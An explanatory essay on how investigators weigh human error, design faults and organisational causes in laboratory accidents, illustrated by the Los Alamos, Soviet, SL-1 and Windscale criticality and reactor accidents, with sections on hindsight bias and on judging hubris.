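# Human error and system design in the analysis of laboratory accidents, from Los Alamos to AI research

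## What an accident analysis decides

Accident analysis is the reconstruction of a harmful event to find out why it happened and how to prevent a recurrence. In research with dangerous technology, much of the work is deciding how much the operators, the design of their equipment and the organisation that employed them each contributed. Investigators have had to decide this for accidents involving nuclear material since 1945, later for those involving particle accelerators, and most recently for those involving experiments on AI models.

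On 21 August 1945, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, an experimenter was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a ball of plutonium when he dropped one onto the pile. This set off a burst of radiation that killed him within a month. An investigator could accurately report only that he dropped the brick, or only that the arrangement he was working with allowed a dropped brick to kill, but a laboratory would respond quite differently to each report.

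### Causes and kinds of cause

Something is usually considered a cause of an accident if the harm would not have occurred without it. Dropping the brick meets this test, and so does the way the experiment was arranged. If the experimenter had raised the bricks from below, on a platform that fell away when he let go, the same slip would have pulled the pile apart.

The test includes many conditions that no report would list as causes, such as gravity, without which the accident would not have happened either. It can also miss faults that matter. Suppose an alarm has a flat battery and somebody has also cut its wire. Fixing either fault alone would have left the alarm silent, so an analyst who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. The analyst therefore has to test them together as well. This problem arises in laboratories with several layers of protection, where more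 than one layer may be out of order at the time of an accident.

The vocabulary of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees Los Alamos today, is a fair starting point for sorting the remaining causes. *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard that DOE sites can use for investigations, defines an active error as a wrong action or an omission that has immediate, observable and undesirable results. It lists violations separately, as knowing departures from a requirement, made without intent to do harm and often as shortcuts to get the job done. It is convenient to count both as active errors, since in both cases someone working directly with the system does something that takes effect at once.

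A latent condition is a weakness in design, procedure, training or management that lies unnoticed until an event exposes it. A design fault is a property of the equipment or software that lets a foreseeable event cause harm. An organisational cause is a decision, incentive or habit of the institution that made the accident more likely. These categories overlap, but this causes few problems because "latent" describes how a weakness lay hidden, while "design" and "organisational" describe where it needs fixing.

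A Soviet accident shows how the labels apply. On 9 April 1953, at the weapons laboratory in Sarov, an operator was preparing to bring the two parts of a plutonium assembly together by remote control. Steel stops set how close the parts could come. His active error was to install stops 5 mm thick instead of the planned 10 mm. The parts closed too far, and the chain reaction melted about 70 grams of the core. The table that lifted the lower part had no fast, gravity-driven shutdown, and the investigators wrote that its automatic safety features guarded only against slow changes, which is a design fault. The operator was also working alone, against the rules, while most of the team was at lunch, and why he was able to is an organisational question.

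DOE expects a human act to trigger most incidents, and notes that the act need not be a mistake, since a procedure may have called for it. Investigators would find such an act just before almost every accident, so finding one is weak evidence that the person who acted was the main problem.

### The stop rule

Every cause has causes of its own. Suppose an operator picked up the wrong part because two similar parts were kept in the same drawer. They were kept together because nobody had written a storage rule, and nobody had written one because the laboratory had left its safety post vacant for a year to save money. The investigator has to stop somewhere along this chain, and the stopping point determines what the report calls the cause. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that naming a cause after the event depends on a pragmatic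 "stop-rule" for ending the analysis.

Investigators seldom write down their rule for when to stop tracing causes. They tend to stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of failure, or when they reach something their client can change. An investigator working for the head of the operating team, who controls training and little else, may well stop at the fact that the operator was holding the wrong part. One working for the body that funds the laboratory may go on to the vacant post. Both investigators can be honest and agree on every fact, yet name different causes that each pass the counterfactual test.

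The analyst's view of how accidents happen also shapes the findings, even before the first interview. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) traces this effect from a model's assumptions, through the procedure built on them, to the findings. One of its examples is the domino model of the 1930s, which depicts an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of them mainly concerned with the person. An analyst who looks for the factors those dominoes represent will produce findings mainly about a person.

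Even a single analyst can change emphasis between accounts of the same accidents. Richard Malenfant, a Los Alamos physicist, reviewed the laboratory's first criticality accidents (unintended nuclear chain reactions) half a century later. His *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant 1996) held management negligent over the 1945 death for failing to see the need for effective safety controls. He closed a later set of slides on the same accidents, *Criticality Safety*, with the line "Regulations do not prevent accidents - people do." The two positions partly agree, since the 1996 paper also left the final responsibility for safe operation with the operators. But a reader would learn from the paper to put at least two independent safety mechanisms on every experiment, and from the slides to rely on attention and experience.

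Causes are still not a matter of taste, because a counterfactual claim can be false, and a reconstruction can sometimes prove it. Analysts use the stop rule to choose among the true claims, so a reader needs to know what the rule was.

### Three questions in one report

Accident reports often merge three separate questions: what caused the harm, what change would best prevent a repeat, and who deserves blame. Each requires different evidence. A reconstruction of the event gives the best evidence of the cause. Choosing a preventive change requires estimates of future failure rates and costs, and the best change may be a device that nobody had thought of at the time. Blame depends on what a person knew, intended and was in a position to do. A supervisor who takes a reckless risk that happens to cause no harm may deserve more blame than an operator who causes harm through a slip of the hand.

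DOE's stated purpose for causal analysis covers finding causes and correcting deficiencies, but not assigning blame. There are practical reasons to leave blame out. In *To Err Is Human* (2000), its study of errors in American health care, the Institute of Medicine pointed out that blaming an individual leaves the contributing factors unchanged, so the same error is likely to recur. Blame also affects what people tell investigators. Analysts told the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run DOE sites, that workers and managers become very open once they understand that nobody is using the interview to assign blame. These are the analysts' impressions, without a comparison group, but they are plausible.

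An institution cannot ignore blame altogether, because some accidents involve recklessness or sabotage. But it can decide blame separately, as in what safety researchers call a just culture, a policy of punishing recklessness and sabotage but not honest error.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an operator moves a hazardous part by hand 200 times a year and slips on average once in 1,000 moves. Every slip causes an accident. The chance of a year without an accident is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%.

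Management can pay for training that halves the slips, or it can install an interlock, a device that physically blocks the dangerous movement. The interlock fails once in every 100 times that someone needs it. With the interlock, an accident requires both a slip and an interlock failure in the same operation, and if the two are independent, their probabilities multiply.

| Arrangement | Accident chance per operation | Accident chance per year |
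|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 1,000 | about 18% |
| Training that halves the slips | 1 in 2,000 | about 9.5% |
| Independent interlock | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.2% |
| Interlock that shares a cause with one slip in ten | about 1 in 9,200 | about 2.2% |

Even an interlock that worked only half the time would be as effective as the training. But in every row the accident begins with a slip, so an investigator who asks only what triggered it will write "operator error" each time and probably recommend the training.

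If nothing changes, the chance of at least one accident over ten years is about 86%, and it would be the same for any other operator with the same slip rate. Analysts apply this reasoning to blame in the substitution test, by asking whether an equally competent person in the same situation would probably have done the same.

The 0.2% figure holds only if the operator's slips and the interlock's failures are independent. Suppose the operator slips mostly at the end of long shifts, and on long shifts also switches the interlock off to save time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. If one slip in ten happens while the interlock is off, the yearly chance of an accident rises roughly elevenfold, to 2.2%. If every slip does, the chance returns to 18%, the same as with no interlock.

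Safeguards have failed in ways that simply multiplying their failure probabilities does not account for. At Los Alamos in April 1952, a team brought together a stack of 11 uranium plates, too many to be safe, after two people had independently made an error in the calculation. The rules required a graph of the earlier measurements, which would have shown the danger, but nobody had drawn it. A year earlier, at the same laboratory, the safety device started the chain reaction when, on shutdown, it lifted one mass of uranium out of a water tank so fast that the mass swung towards another. Neither accident injured anyone, because the crews were working by remote control.

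### Hindsight bias

All three questions require the investigator, who already knows the outcome, to judge what people could have known beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects judgement.

In his first experiment, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. The passages described the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two cases of psychotherapy. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence reporting a different outcome as what had happened, so three of these groups received a false report. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome given the passage.

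English-speaking students who read about the Gurkhas without an ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% without an ending and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons in the experiment, and the estimate was higher in every one when the outcome had been reported, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed without a report, the more a report of it raised the odds readers gave it. This is a problem for accident investigators because they mostly study unlikely events.

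The outcome readers were given also affected how relevant they found particular details. The passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of that detail at 5.78 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11.

Fischhoff granted that it can be reasonable to revise an estimate after learning the result, since someone who has seen several similar wars learns something from one more. His other two experiments therefore asked for estimates that knowing the outcome should not affect. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and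 the gap was 8.7 points. This last task resembles an investigator's task of deciding what an operator should have foreseen, and sincerely trying to set the outcome aside made little difference.

Direct repeats of the work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a standardised effect of 0.60, which psychologists would call medium. The other two attempts failed. *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), reports no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a small effect, 0.12, across all comparisons pooled. Pinto (2024) describes the result of the other attempt in almost the same words, so the two may well share one sample. Researchers have also found the bias by other methods and in other settings, including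 medical diagnosis and labour disputes, and had published more than 800 papers on it by 2012. The bias is probably real, but nobody can say how large it is in a given investigation, and students reading about a colonial war are in a quite different position from engineers reading control-room logs. A laboratory could easily borrow Fischhoff's design by giving the records up to the last minute before the accident to an engineer who does not know what followed, and asking what seems likely to happen next.

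### Hubris

Hindsight bias makes it easy to accuse the people involved in an accident of hubris, because they went ahead and it ended badly. By that standard, everyone who has an accident is guilty of hubris and nobody else is, so the accusation doesn't explain why the accident happened.

Hubris can be tested for if it means disregarding a specific warning that existed before the accident. The warning has to name the hazard in question. "Somebody will get hurt here one day" is too general, since it is true of most laboratories, but an earlier accident of the same kind counts if the people concerned knew about it. The warning also has to have reached someone with the power to act, and that person has to have dismissed it without serious consideration. Someone who weighed the warning, gave reasons and got it wrong made an error of judgement, which is a less serious charge. An investigator can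 check each of these points against dated documents. Whether the disregard also caused the accident is a separate question, since the step the warning called for might not have prevented it.

Documents do not entirely remove hindsight bias. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff traced his research partly to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which showed how the bias led people to blame the American naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that were "buried in noise" before the attack. A memo that predicts the accident looks less damning if the same office received forty-nine other equally specific memos that year that came to nothing, so the investigator has to read those as well.

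## Accidents set off by hand at Los Alamos and SL-1, 1945–1961

When a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. The material is critical when, on average, exactly one of these splits another nucleus. A small ball of plutonium is not critical by itself because too many neutrons escape through its surface. A neutron reflector, such as a layer of tungsten carbide or beryllium around the ball, scatters some of them back in and can make the ball critical without any added plutonium. A reactor contains more than enough fuel to be critical, and operators keep it shut down with control rods that absorb neutrons. Withdrawing a rod leaves more neutrons to carry on the reaction. Slightly above critical, the power rises slowly enough to control, because the reaction still depends on a small share of neutrons that emerge seconds after a fission. A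 little further above critical, the material becomes prompt critical, which means the reaction can sustain itself without these delayed neutrons. The power can then multiply many times over in a few thousandths of a second. The burst ends when the heat expands the material or boils the water around it, usually before anybody can react.

### Daghlian and Slotin

Harry Daghlian dropped the brick at Los Alamos on 21 August 1945. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision*, by the American and Russian specialists McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), gives the fullest technical account of his accident. The bricks weighed 4.4 kg each, and the nickel-coated ball of plutonium weighed 6.2 kg. Daghlian was working alone, apart from an Army guard who had no part in the experiment. As he moved the last brick over the pile, the neutron counters showed that adding it would take the assembly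 past critical. He began to withdraw his hand, but the brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the pile.

Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the pile apart. By then about 10^16 fissions had occurred, releasing roughly enough heat to bring a litre of water to the boil. He received an estimated 510 rem and died 28 days later. Without treatment, a dose of 400 to 500 rem kills about half the people who receive it. The guard received about 50 rem.

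The counters worked, and Daghlian read them correctly and saw the danger in time. He was right to take the brick away, but doing so meant moving a heavy object by hand above a pile that would become critical if he dropped it.

Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing several people at Los Alamos how to create a critical assembly. He used the same ball of plutonium, but this time the reflector was two hollow half-shells of beryllium, with the ball sitting in the lower one. Slotin lowered the upper shell with his left hand, his thumb in an opening at the top, until one edge touched the lower shell. The opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver, which kept the gap open. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed.

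Slotin got the shell off again, probably in less than half a second. The burst produced about 3 × 10^15 fissions, less than a third as many as in Daghlian's accident. Of the eight people in the room, Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later, and the others received between 37 and 360 rem.

### Was Slotin guilty of hubris?

Slotin is criticized first for using a screwdriver to keep the shells apart. By the usual account, he left out the spacers that would have kept them apart even if the screwdriver slipped. McLaughlin and colleagues confirm that he used a screwdriver but do not mention spacers. It is therefore unclear whether he committed a violation by breaking a written rule, or only departed from a custom or chose the worse of two methods that the laboratory tolerated.

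Popular accounts add that Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first nuclear reactor, told Slotin he would be dead within a year if he kept doing the experiment that way. If so, Fermi gave a specific warning to the man who could act on it. But the accounts date from after Slotin's death, when hindsight bias could easily have turned a colleague's vague unease into the memory of a clear prediction. A letter or notebook entry from before the accident would be far stronger evidence.

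Even without Fermi, Slotin had enough warning, because he almost certainly knew that a slip of the hand with the same plutonium had killed Daghlian. He still relied on a screwdriver, with seven other people in the room, which suggests that he gave the warning little weight. No record shows how he reasoned, but overconfidence seems a fair description.

That explanation of the accident is incomplete, because the laboratory's managers had received the same warning and still let physicists go on bringing plutonium and reflectors together by hand after Daghlian's death. On 6 June 1945, before Daghlian's accident, a Los Alamos team had stacked 35 kg of enriched uranium cubes in a plastic box, placed the box in a tank and let in water, which acts as a reflector. The box leaked, and the uranium became critical before the water had covered it. The team had no device for stopping the reaction quickly,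 and the drain valve was 15 feet from the inlet valve. Three people received significant doses. Within a year, the laboratory had three accidents in which an assembly became critical while people were working next to it.

The substitution test gives a mixed result. It counts against Slotin's choice of the screwdriver, because an equally competent physicist might well have used spacers. But any physicist doing the demonstration at Los Alamos that spring would probably have done it by hand, because that was how the laboratory worked. Malenfant accused management of negligence over the 1945 death, and the charge is stronger for 1946, when management already had that death to learn from.

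The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, eventually attributed both Los Alamos accidents to the method of work. A table in its *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists their cause as "Hand stacking reflector". That is a useful place to stop tracing causes, since a laboratory can ban hand stacking but cannot eliminate slips.

### A quarter of a mile away

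After Slotin's death, Los Alamos moved experiments of this kind to remote control, with the operators about a quarter of a mile from the assembly. Mistakes still caused accidental bursts. In a foreword to the review, Hugh Paxton, who worked at the site in its early decades, recalled that the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!" at the first one. He added that, because of the distance, none of these bursts had consequences, although the errors behind them should have been avoided.

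Two of the bursts came from Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of about 54 kg of highly enriched uranium that Los Alamos used to make short pulses of neutrons. In February 1954 the operators apparently added reactivity by mistake before the chain reaction had started, and got a burst about six times the usual size. In February 1957 a large mass of graphite and polyethylene, moved close to the sphere for irradiation, acted as a neutron reflector. Either the team underestimated its effect or the material slumped towards the sphere, and the burst reached 1.2 × 10^17 fissions, forty times as many as in Slotin's accident. The uranium warped and came close to melting near the centre, but nobody received a significant dose.

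In 1957, as in 1945 and 1946, the physical error was too much reflector too close to the metal. Distance explains most of the difference in outcome. Radiation dose falls with the square of the distance, so a person 400 metres away receives about 1/160,000 of the dose at one metre. If Slotin was about a metre from the ball, a burst forty times larger than his would have given a person 400 metres away roughly half a rem, before allowing for the air and walls between them. This is a rough estimate because the two assemblies leaked neutrons differently, but no likely correction would make the dose dangerous.

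Remote control protected people only during the steps it covered. In December 1949 an operator at Los Alamos was testing how fast two new control rods dropped into a small reactor. He first pulled out each rod separately by hand, which was safe because the other rod kept the reactor subcritical. Then he pulled out both together. Nearly all the instruments were off, and nobody immediately noticed the resulting power burst. He received a dose of only 2.5 rad, comparable here to 2.5 rem.

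Soviet and Russian laboratories also built remote machines, but people continued to die doing the steps that still had to be done by hand. On the evening of 5 April 1968, at the weapons laboratory then called Chelyabinsk-70, two specialists stayed after hours to finish a second experiment. It repeated one from earlier that day, but with a polyethylene ball filling the hollow centre of the uranium core. The senior man lowered the upper half of a heavy uranium reflector with an overhead hoist while his colleague guided it with both hands. They had left the lower half where it had been for the first experiment, which was too close to the core. The instrument that should have warned them was off, and the control room, where the rules required a third specialist, was empty. The junior man died after three days and the senior man after 54.

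The investigators blamed "overconfidence and haste", and noted that both men had theatre tickets for that evening. The charge of hubris has better support here than in Slotin's case. A laboratory rule required experimenters to assume that any system they had not measured was critical, and the senior man disregarded it when he prepared the procedure. After the burst, he wrote in his log that the polyethylene had contributed more than he expected. But the investigators also criticised managers and radiation-protection staff for insufficient control. The crew could not lower the upper reflector from the control room, so they would have had to stand beside the machine even if they had followed every rule.

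On 17 June 1997 an experimenter at Sarov was rebuilding an assembly that had worked safely in 1972. His laboratory had a remote machine that brought the two halves of an assembly together while the operators sat behind about three metres of concrete, but someone had to stack the parts of each half by hand. When he copied the dimensions from the 1972 logbook, he wrote down the outer diameter of the copper reflector as 265 mm instead of 205 mm. The largest copper shells available gave him a reflector 258 mm across, so he put far too much copper below the uranium core. He then reached over with the first upper shell, and it dropped into place.

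There was a flash of light. The experimenter left the room, shut the door and reported the accident. He had received about 4,850 rad and died within three days. The machine's emergency system dropped the table under the assembly, as designed, but this did not stop the chain reaction because the whole critical mass was on the table. The reaction continued for six and a half days, until a remotely operated vacuum gripper lifted most of the assembly out of its outermost copper shell.

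McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the accident mainly to the experimenter's misjudgement of the state of the assembly. He was also working alone and without completed paperwork, both against the rules. But a second person comparing two numbers would probably have caught the copying error, and with a lifting device operated from the control room, nobody would have been beside the assembly when the shell fell. The table below compares these accidents with the two at Lady Godiva.

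| Accident | Fissions | Nearest people | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, August 1945 | 10^16 | One hand over the assembly | 1 |
| Los Alamos, May 1946 | 3 × 10^15 | One hand on the assembly | 1 |
| Los Alamos, February 1954 | 5.6 × 10^16 | About a quarter of a mile | 0 |
| Los Alamos, February 1957 | 1.2 × 10^17 | About a quarter of a mile | 0 |
| Chelyabinsk-70, April 1968 | 6 × 10^16 | 0.5 and 1.7 metres | 2 |
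| Sarov, June 1997 | 4 × 10^15 in the first burst | Beside the assembly | 1 |

The review covers 38 accidents in reactors and critical experiments. Eight of them killed a total of twelve people. The size of the burst is a poor predictor of whether anyone died, but in all eight fatal accidents the victims were close to the assembly or reactor without adequate shielding.

### The SL-1 reactor

Three of those twelve deaths occurred at SL-1, a small boiling-water reactor at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho. It was a prototype of the power plants the US Army wanted for remote bases. Argonne National Laboratory designed it, Combustion Engineering operated it under contract to the Atomic Energy Commission, and soldiers worked the shifts.

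The SL-1 reactor had been shut down for maintenance since 23 December 1960. On 3 January 1961 the day crew placed 44 cobalt devices in the core to measure the flow of neutrons. Workers had taken the control-rod drives apart to allow this, and three soldiers on the evening shift had to reassemble them. This required lifting each rod by hand, but only by a few inches.

At 9:01 p.m. an alarm sounded at the site's fire stations. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the best available evidence is that somebody had pulled the central rod up as fast as he could. Power peaked at about 20,000 megawatts in a reactor designed for 3. Steam drove the water above the core upward in a single mass, with enough force to lift the reactor vessel about nine feet. Two of the men died at once, and the third died of a head injury two hours later.

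General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962* describes how engineers dismantling the reactor found the central rod jammed at a height corresponding to a 20-inch withdrawal. They found no way of moving the rod, other than a pull by hand, that would explain the significant evidence. An earlier article in the journal *Nucleonics*, *AEC's Pittman Reports on the SL-1 Accident*, had allowed that the loss of neutron-absorbing boron from the core could have set off the accident. The dismantling made this explanation much less likely. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident*, a later review in a nuclear newsletter, adds that the motor drives were too slow to cause such a burst and that investigators had ruled out an explosive charge.

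A 20-inch lift was dangerous because of how Argonne had designed the core. Only five rods were in use, and the central one had a very large effect on reactivity. The Atomic Energy Commission's board of investigation estimated in *SL-1 Accident* (1961) that raising the central rod alone by about 17 inches would make the cold reactor critical. This had been possible ever since the reactor first started up. Atomic Insights puts the point of prompt criticality at 20 inches. No equipment stopped a person from lifting the rod that far, and the board noted that a mechanical restraint would have prevented the accident it envisioned.

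The core was also in poor condition. Argonne had attached strips containing boron to the fuel to absorb some of the neutrons while the fuel was fresh. The strips bowed, and an inspection in August 1960 showed that large pieces were missing. By one rough estimate, 18% of the boron was gone, and in November the operators added cadmium to compensate. The board thought the loss might have contributed to the accident, since it reduced the distance the rod had to travel. McLaughlin and colleagues consider the accident probably independent of the core's condition. Their view is more persuasive because one rod could already make the reactor critical when the core was new, though a larger shutdown margin might have made the burst smaller.

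### Why the rod came up

None of this explains why a soldier would pull the rod so far. The board thought an accidental pull of that distance extremely improbable, unless the rod was stuck and came free while one or more of the men were pulling hard on it. The board had no direct evidence for a stuck rod and called this explanation only less implausible than the alternatives.

The record of the rods gives the idea some support. Rods had often failed to move freely, and they did so more often in the last months. When operators shut the reactor down on 23 December, two of the five rods did not drop and a third dropped half an inch and stuck. But the central rod dropped cleanly, in 0.81 seconds. Witnesses told the board that it had never given trouble, although the log recorded at least one failure to fall freely. They mostly blamed the sticking on the seals around the drive shafts, which would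 not explain a rod that jammed inside the core. One chief operator disagreed. He believed that the rods' channels had narrowed. Workers had been able to fit a dummy rod into one of the channels only after cutting several inches off its end.

The rival story is that one of the men raised the rod deliberately. Local News 8, a regional broadcaster, reports that his wife had telephoned that evening to ask for a divorce, and that there were rumours of an affair between her and another member of the crew. It also reports that nobody ever found evidence of foul play. The board had already written in May 1961 that no known evidence supported sabotage. The physical evidence fits both stories, since the rod would have ended up at the same height whether it was pulled in anger or suddenly came free. The deliberate version therefore rests on a supposed motive, while the accidental version at least relies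 on a documented fault. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024), a chapter of the site's official history, leaves the question open. Ten years after the accident, the commission's table still gave the cause as "Under study".

Some people have suspected the authorities of inventing the murder-suicide story to protect the reactor's designers. In the New York Post's *The shocking inside story of the world’s first fatal nuclear explosion*, a former safety analyst at the Idaho laboratory says that the commission never mentioned a stuck rod. But the board's chairman set out that explanation in a memorandum of 10 May 1961, which Congress printed the following month. She also says that the laboratory still blames a "crazy man", but Idaho National Laboratory writes on its website that the evidence does not support the murder-suicide rumour, and mentions a primitive design and logbook entries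 about the central rod sticking.

Even if the story were true and one man were to blame for deliberate killing, the engineering problem would be largely the same, because the design let one person standing on top of the reactor destroy it with a single pull.

### Responsibility without a known trigger

The SL-1 board had to report before anyone had taken the reactor apart, and it admitted that investigators might never learn what had started the explosion. But it firmly concluded that the core and its controls had deteriorated so far that a prudent operator would have stopped to review them.

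Much of the report concerns things that could have prevented the accident whatever the soldier's reason for pulling the rod. The training procedure for reassembling the drives gave the mechanical steps but did not clearly warn what could happen if someone lifted a rod too far. Nobody was in the control room watching the instruments, which might have shown the reaction building up. Everyone treated handling rods in a shut-down reactor as routine, so no supervisor from Combustion Engineering was there.

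The lack of supervisors on night shifts was partly a matter of policy. The contractor had suggested regular supervision because development work was increasing, but the commission's Idaho office and its Army reactor staff believed that adding supervisors to routine night shifts would defeat part of the project's purpose, which was to learn how such a plant would run with only soldiers at the controls. The test was sensible for a remote base, but it also left a small military crew, without the nuclear training usual for a reactor's staff, in charge of a reactor with known faults.

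The Atomic Energy Commission's board gave Combustion Engineering the immediate responsibility. It then traced responsibility up through the manager of the Idaho office and the director of reactor development to the general manager, who had appointed the board. If the board had considered only the last human act, it would have blamed a dead soldier. Instead, it absolved the military crew as a group, while noting that no evidence showed whether any one man's actions had caused the accident.

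Allan Johnson, the manager of the Atomic Energy Commission's Idaho office, left in December 1961 after nearly eight years. He gave personal reasons, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, people at the site wondered whether the commission had forced him out to show that someone had been held responsible. The commission ordered detailed written procedures for small experimental reactors. Joe Hensheid, who supervised one of them, recalled that two-page documents grew into thick books and that some reactors stayed shut down for two years. He said the years of committee meetings without experiments were hard on everyone.

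Robert Wilson, a member of the commission, told Congress that from then on no reactor design would allow the movement of a single control rod to make the reactor critical. The closely related "one stuck rod" criterion requires that the other rods be able to keep the core shut down even if the most powerful one is stuck fully out. With such a core, a soldier who jerked one rod to the top would not have caused a nuclear accident, whether or not the rod had been stuck.

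Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* reports that several other reactor programmes were already using the rule before the accident. Engineers elsewhere had thought the danger worth designing against, so the criticism of SL-1's design depends much less on hindsight. The commission's safety reviewers nevertheless approved the reactor in 1958. Any judgement of them would depend a good deal on whether they considered the central rod and accepted the risk, or never considered it.

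### What the 22 process accidents had in common

Besides the 38 accidents in reactors and experiments, McLaughlin and colleagues describe 22 process accidents. These happened in plants that make or recover nuclear material, where, unlike in a critical experiment, nobody intends to come near criticality. All but one involved liquids or slurries. They found that each accident had several causes and that equipment failure was a minor factor or not a factor.

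This does not necessarily clear the equipment, though the review can seem to suggest that it does. The review calls the human element the dominant cause in all 22 accidents, then says two pages later that "design, managerial, and operational failures" dominated all of them. The two statements are consistent only if the human element includes the people who designed and managed the plants as well as those who operated them. Used that broadly, the phrase covers every accident and does not help in choosing a remedy.

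A vessel in a process plant could work as its makers intended, with no leak or broken valve, and still be wide enough for the liquid inside to become critical once someone poured in too much. A count of equipment failures would have missed such a vessel. Engineers reduce the danger with favourable geometry, which usually means making the vessel so narrow that most neutrons escape through the walls. Before their first accident, Soviet plants used hardly any of these narrow vessels, because wide ones allowed higher production. By 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of the wide ones.

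The central rod at SL-1 and the falling table at Sarov both moved as their designers intended. In an experiment at the Canadian laboratory at Chalk River, in the late 1940s or early 1950s, a pump that raised the water level in a reactor stopped unless someone pressed a button every ten seconds or so. A technician who wanted to carry a tool to his two colleagues wedged the button with a chip of wood, and the reactor became critical while all three men were on top of it. The button worked as built, and the technician broke his instructions. But a safeguard that someone must press every ten seconds for many minutes gives that person a strong reason to defeat it.

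Investigators blamed one fatal accident mainly on the design of the equipment. On 26 May 1971, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, a team had finished an experiment with 1,790 fuel rods standing in a tank of water. The supervisor ordered a technician to drain the tank through the emergency valve, which took less than half a minute, instead of the slow valve used before. Removing the water should have made the assembly safer, but the plastic plate under the rods was nearly as wide as the tank, and the rush of water made it sag. The rods slid out of their upper holder and fanned out, leaving gaps between them close to the most dangerous spacing. Two people died. The review gives the construction of the assembly as the main cause, since nobody had calculated whether its parts would hold, and hasty actions by the staff as a contributing cause. An investigator with a different rule for when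 to stop looking for causes could have blamed the supervisor's choice of valve.

*Critical experiment accidents* (2011) points out that researchers have paid less attention to the lessons of such experiments than to those of process plants. The finding that no accident had a single cause applies only to the 22 process accidents. The accident rate at process plants gives a rough measure of whether the remedies worked. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one process accident a year. Since the mid-1960s, the rate has been about one in ten years, including the 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan. Operators are unlikely to have become ten times more careful. But the plants changed their vessels, hired safety specialists, measured critical masses and wrote standards during the same years, so the figures do not measure how much of the improvement came from design.

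## Windscale and Chernobyl, 1957–1993: operators blamed first, design later

The American authorities published their criticism of SL-1's design and management within six months of the explosion. Britain had suffered its worst reactor accident a little over three years earlier, at Windscale. The British government cited faults of judgement by the staff in a published summary, and kept the full inquiry report secret for thirty years. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Soviet officials put almost all the blame on the operators and did not mention a dangerous fault in the emergency shutdown system.

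### The fire at Windscale

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors, called piles, that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Each was a large block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel, and fans cooled it by blowing air through the channels. The graphite was a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Fast neutrons also knock carbon atoms out of place in the graphite, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy after Eugene Wigner, the physicist who predicted the effect. When the graphite is warm enough, the atoms fall back into place and release the energy as heat, which can warm nearby graphite and spread the release.

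An unexpected release of energy surprised the staff in 1952. After that, they occasionally released the energy on purpose. They turned off the fans, ran the pile at low power to warm the graphite, then shut the pile down and let the release spread by itself.

The ninth release in Pile 1 began on the evening of 7 October 1957. The next morning the temperatures seemed to be falling, and the physicist in charge concluded that the release was dying out before it had reached the whole pile. Shortly after 11 a.m. the staff heated the pile again. On 10 October, after instruments detected radioactivity in the chimney, workers opened a channel and saw the fuel glowing red. About 150 channels were on fire, and the air that the staff had let in to cool the pile was feeding the flames. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out. On 11 October the staff pumped in water, knowing that it might cause an explosion,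 and then shut off the air. The government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Later estimates of the number of cancers caused by the escaped radioactivity range from about 100 to 240.

Sir William Penney, who led Britain's nuclear weapons research, chaired the inquiry. His board interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October. It concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which the staff had applied too soon and too quickly. The board thought the heat had most probably burst the can around a piece of uranium, which then began to burn.

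The board found from the temperature records that many readings in the graphite were still rising before the second heating. The physicist had therefore misjudged the state of the pile, which was an active error. But the thermocouples that measured the temperature were in the places that became hottest in normal running, with the fans on. During a release the fans were off and the hottest places were elsewhere, so some of the fuel could overheat without anyone noticing. The physicist also had no operating manual for the procedure, only a brief note of instructions. The board could study the charts at leisure and already knew the outcome, which put it at risk of hindsight bias. An equally competent physicist with the same instruments and the same note might well have ordered the second heating.

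Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, was trying to persuade the US Congress to resume sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. He praised Penney's report in his diary for its honesty but feared that publishing it would endanger the agreement. In November the government issued a White Paper instead. It attributed the accident partly to inadequate instruments and partly to faults of judgement by the operating staff, which it traced to organisational weaknesses. But it left out much of the evidence for the other causes, including how little information the operators had. The White Paper angered people at Windscale, who had put out the fire at some risk to themselves and whose response Penney had called "prompt and efficient".

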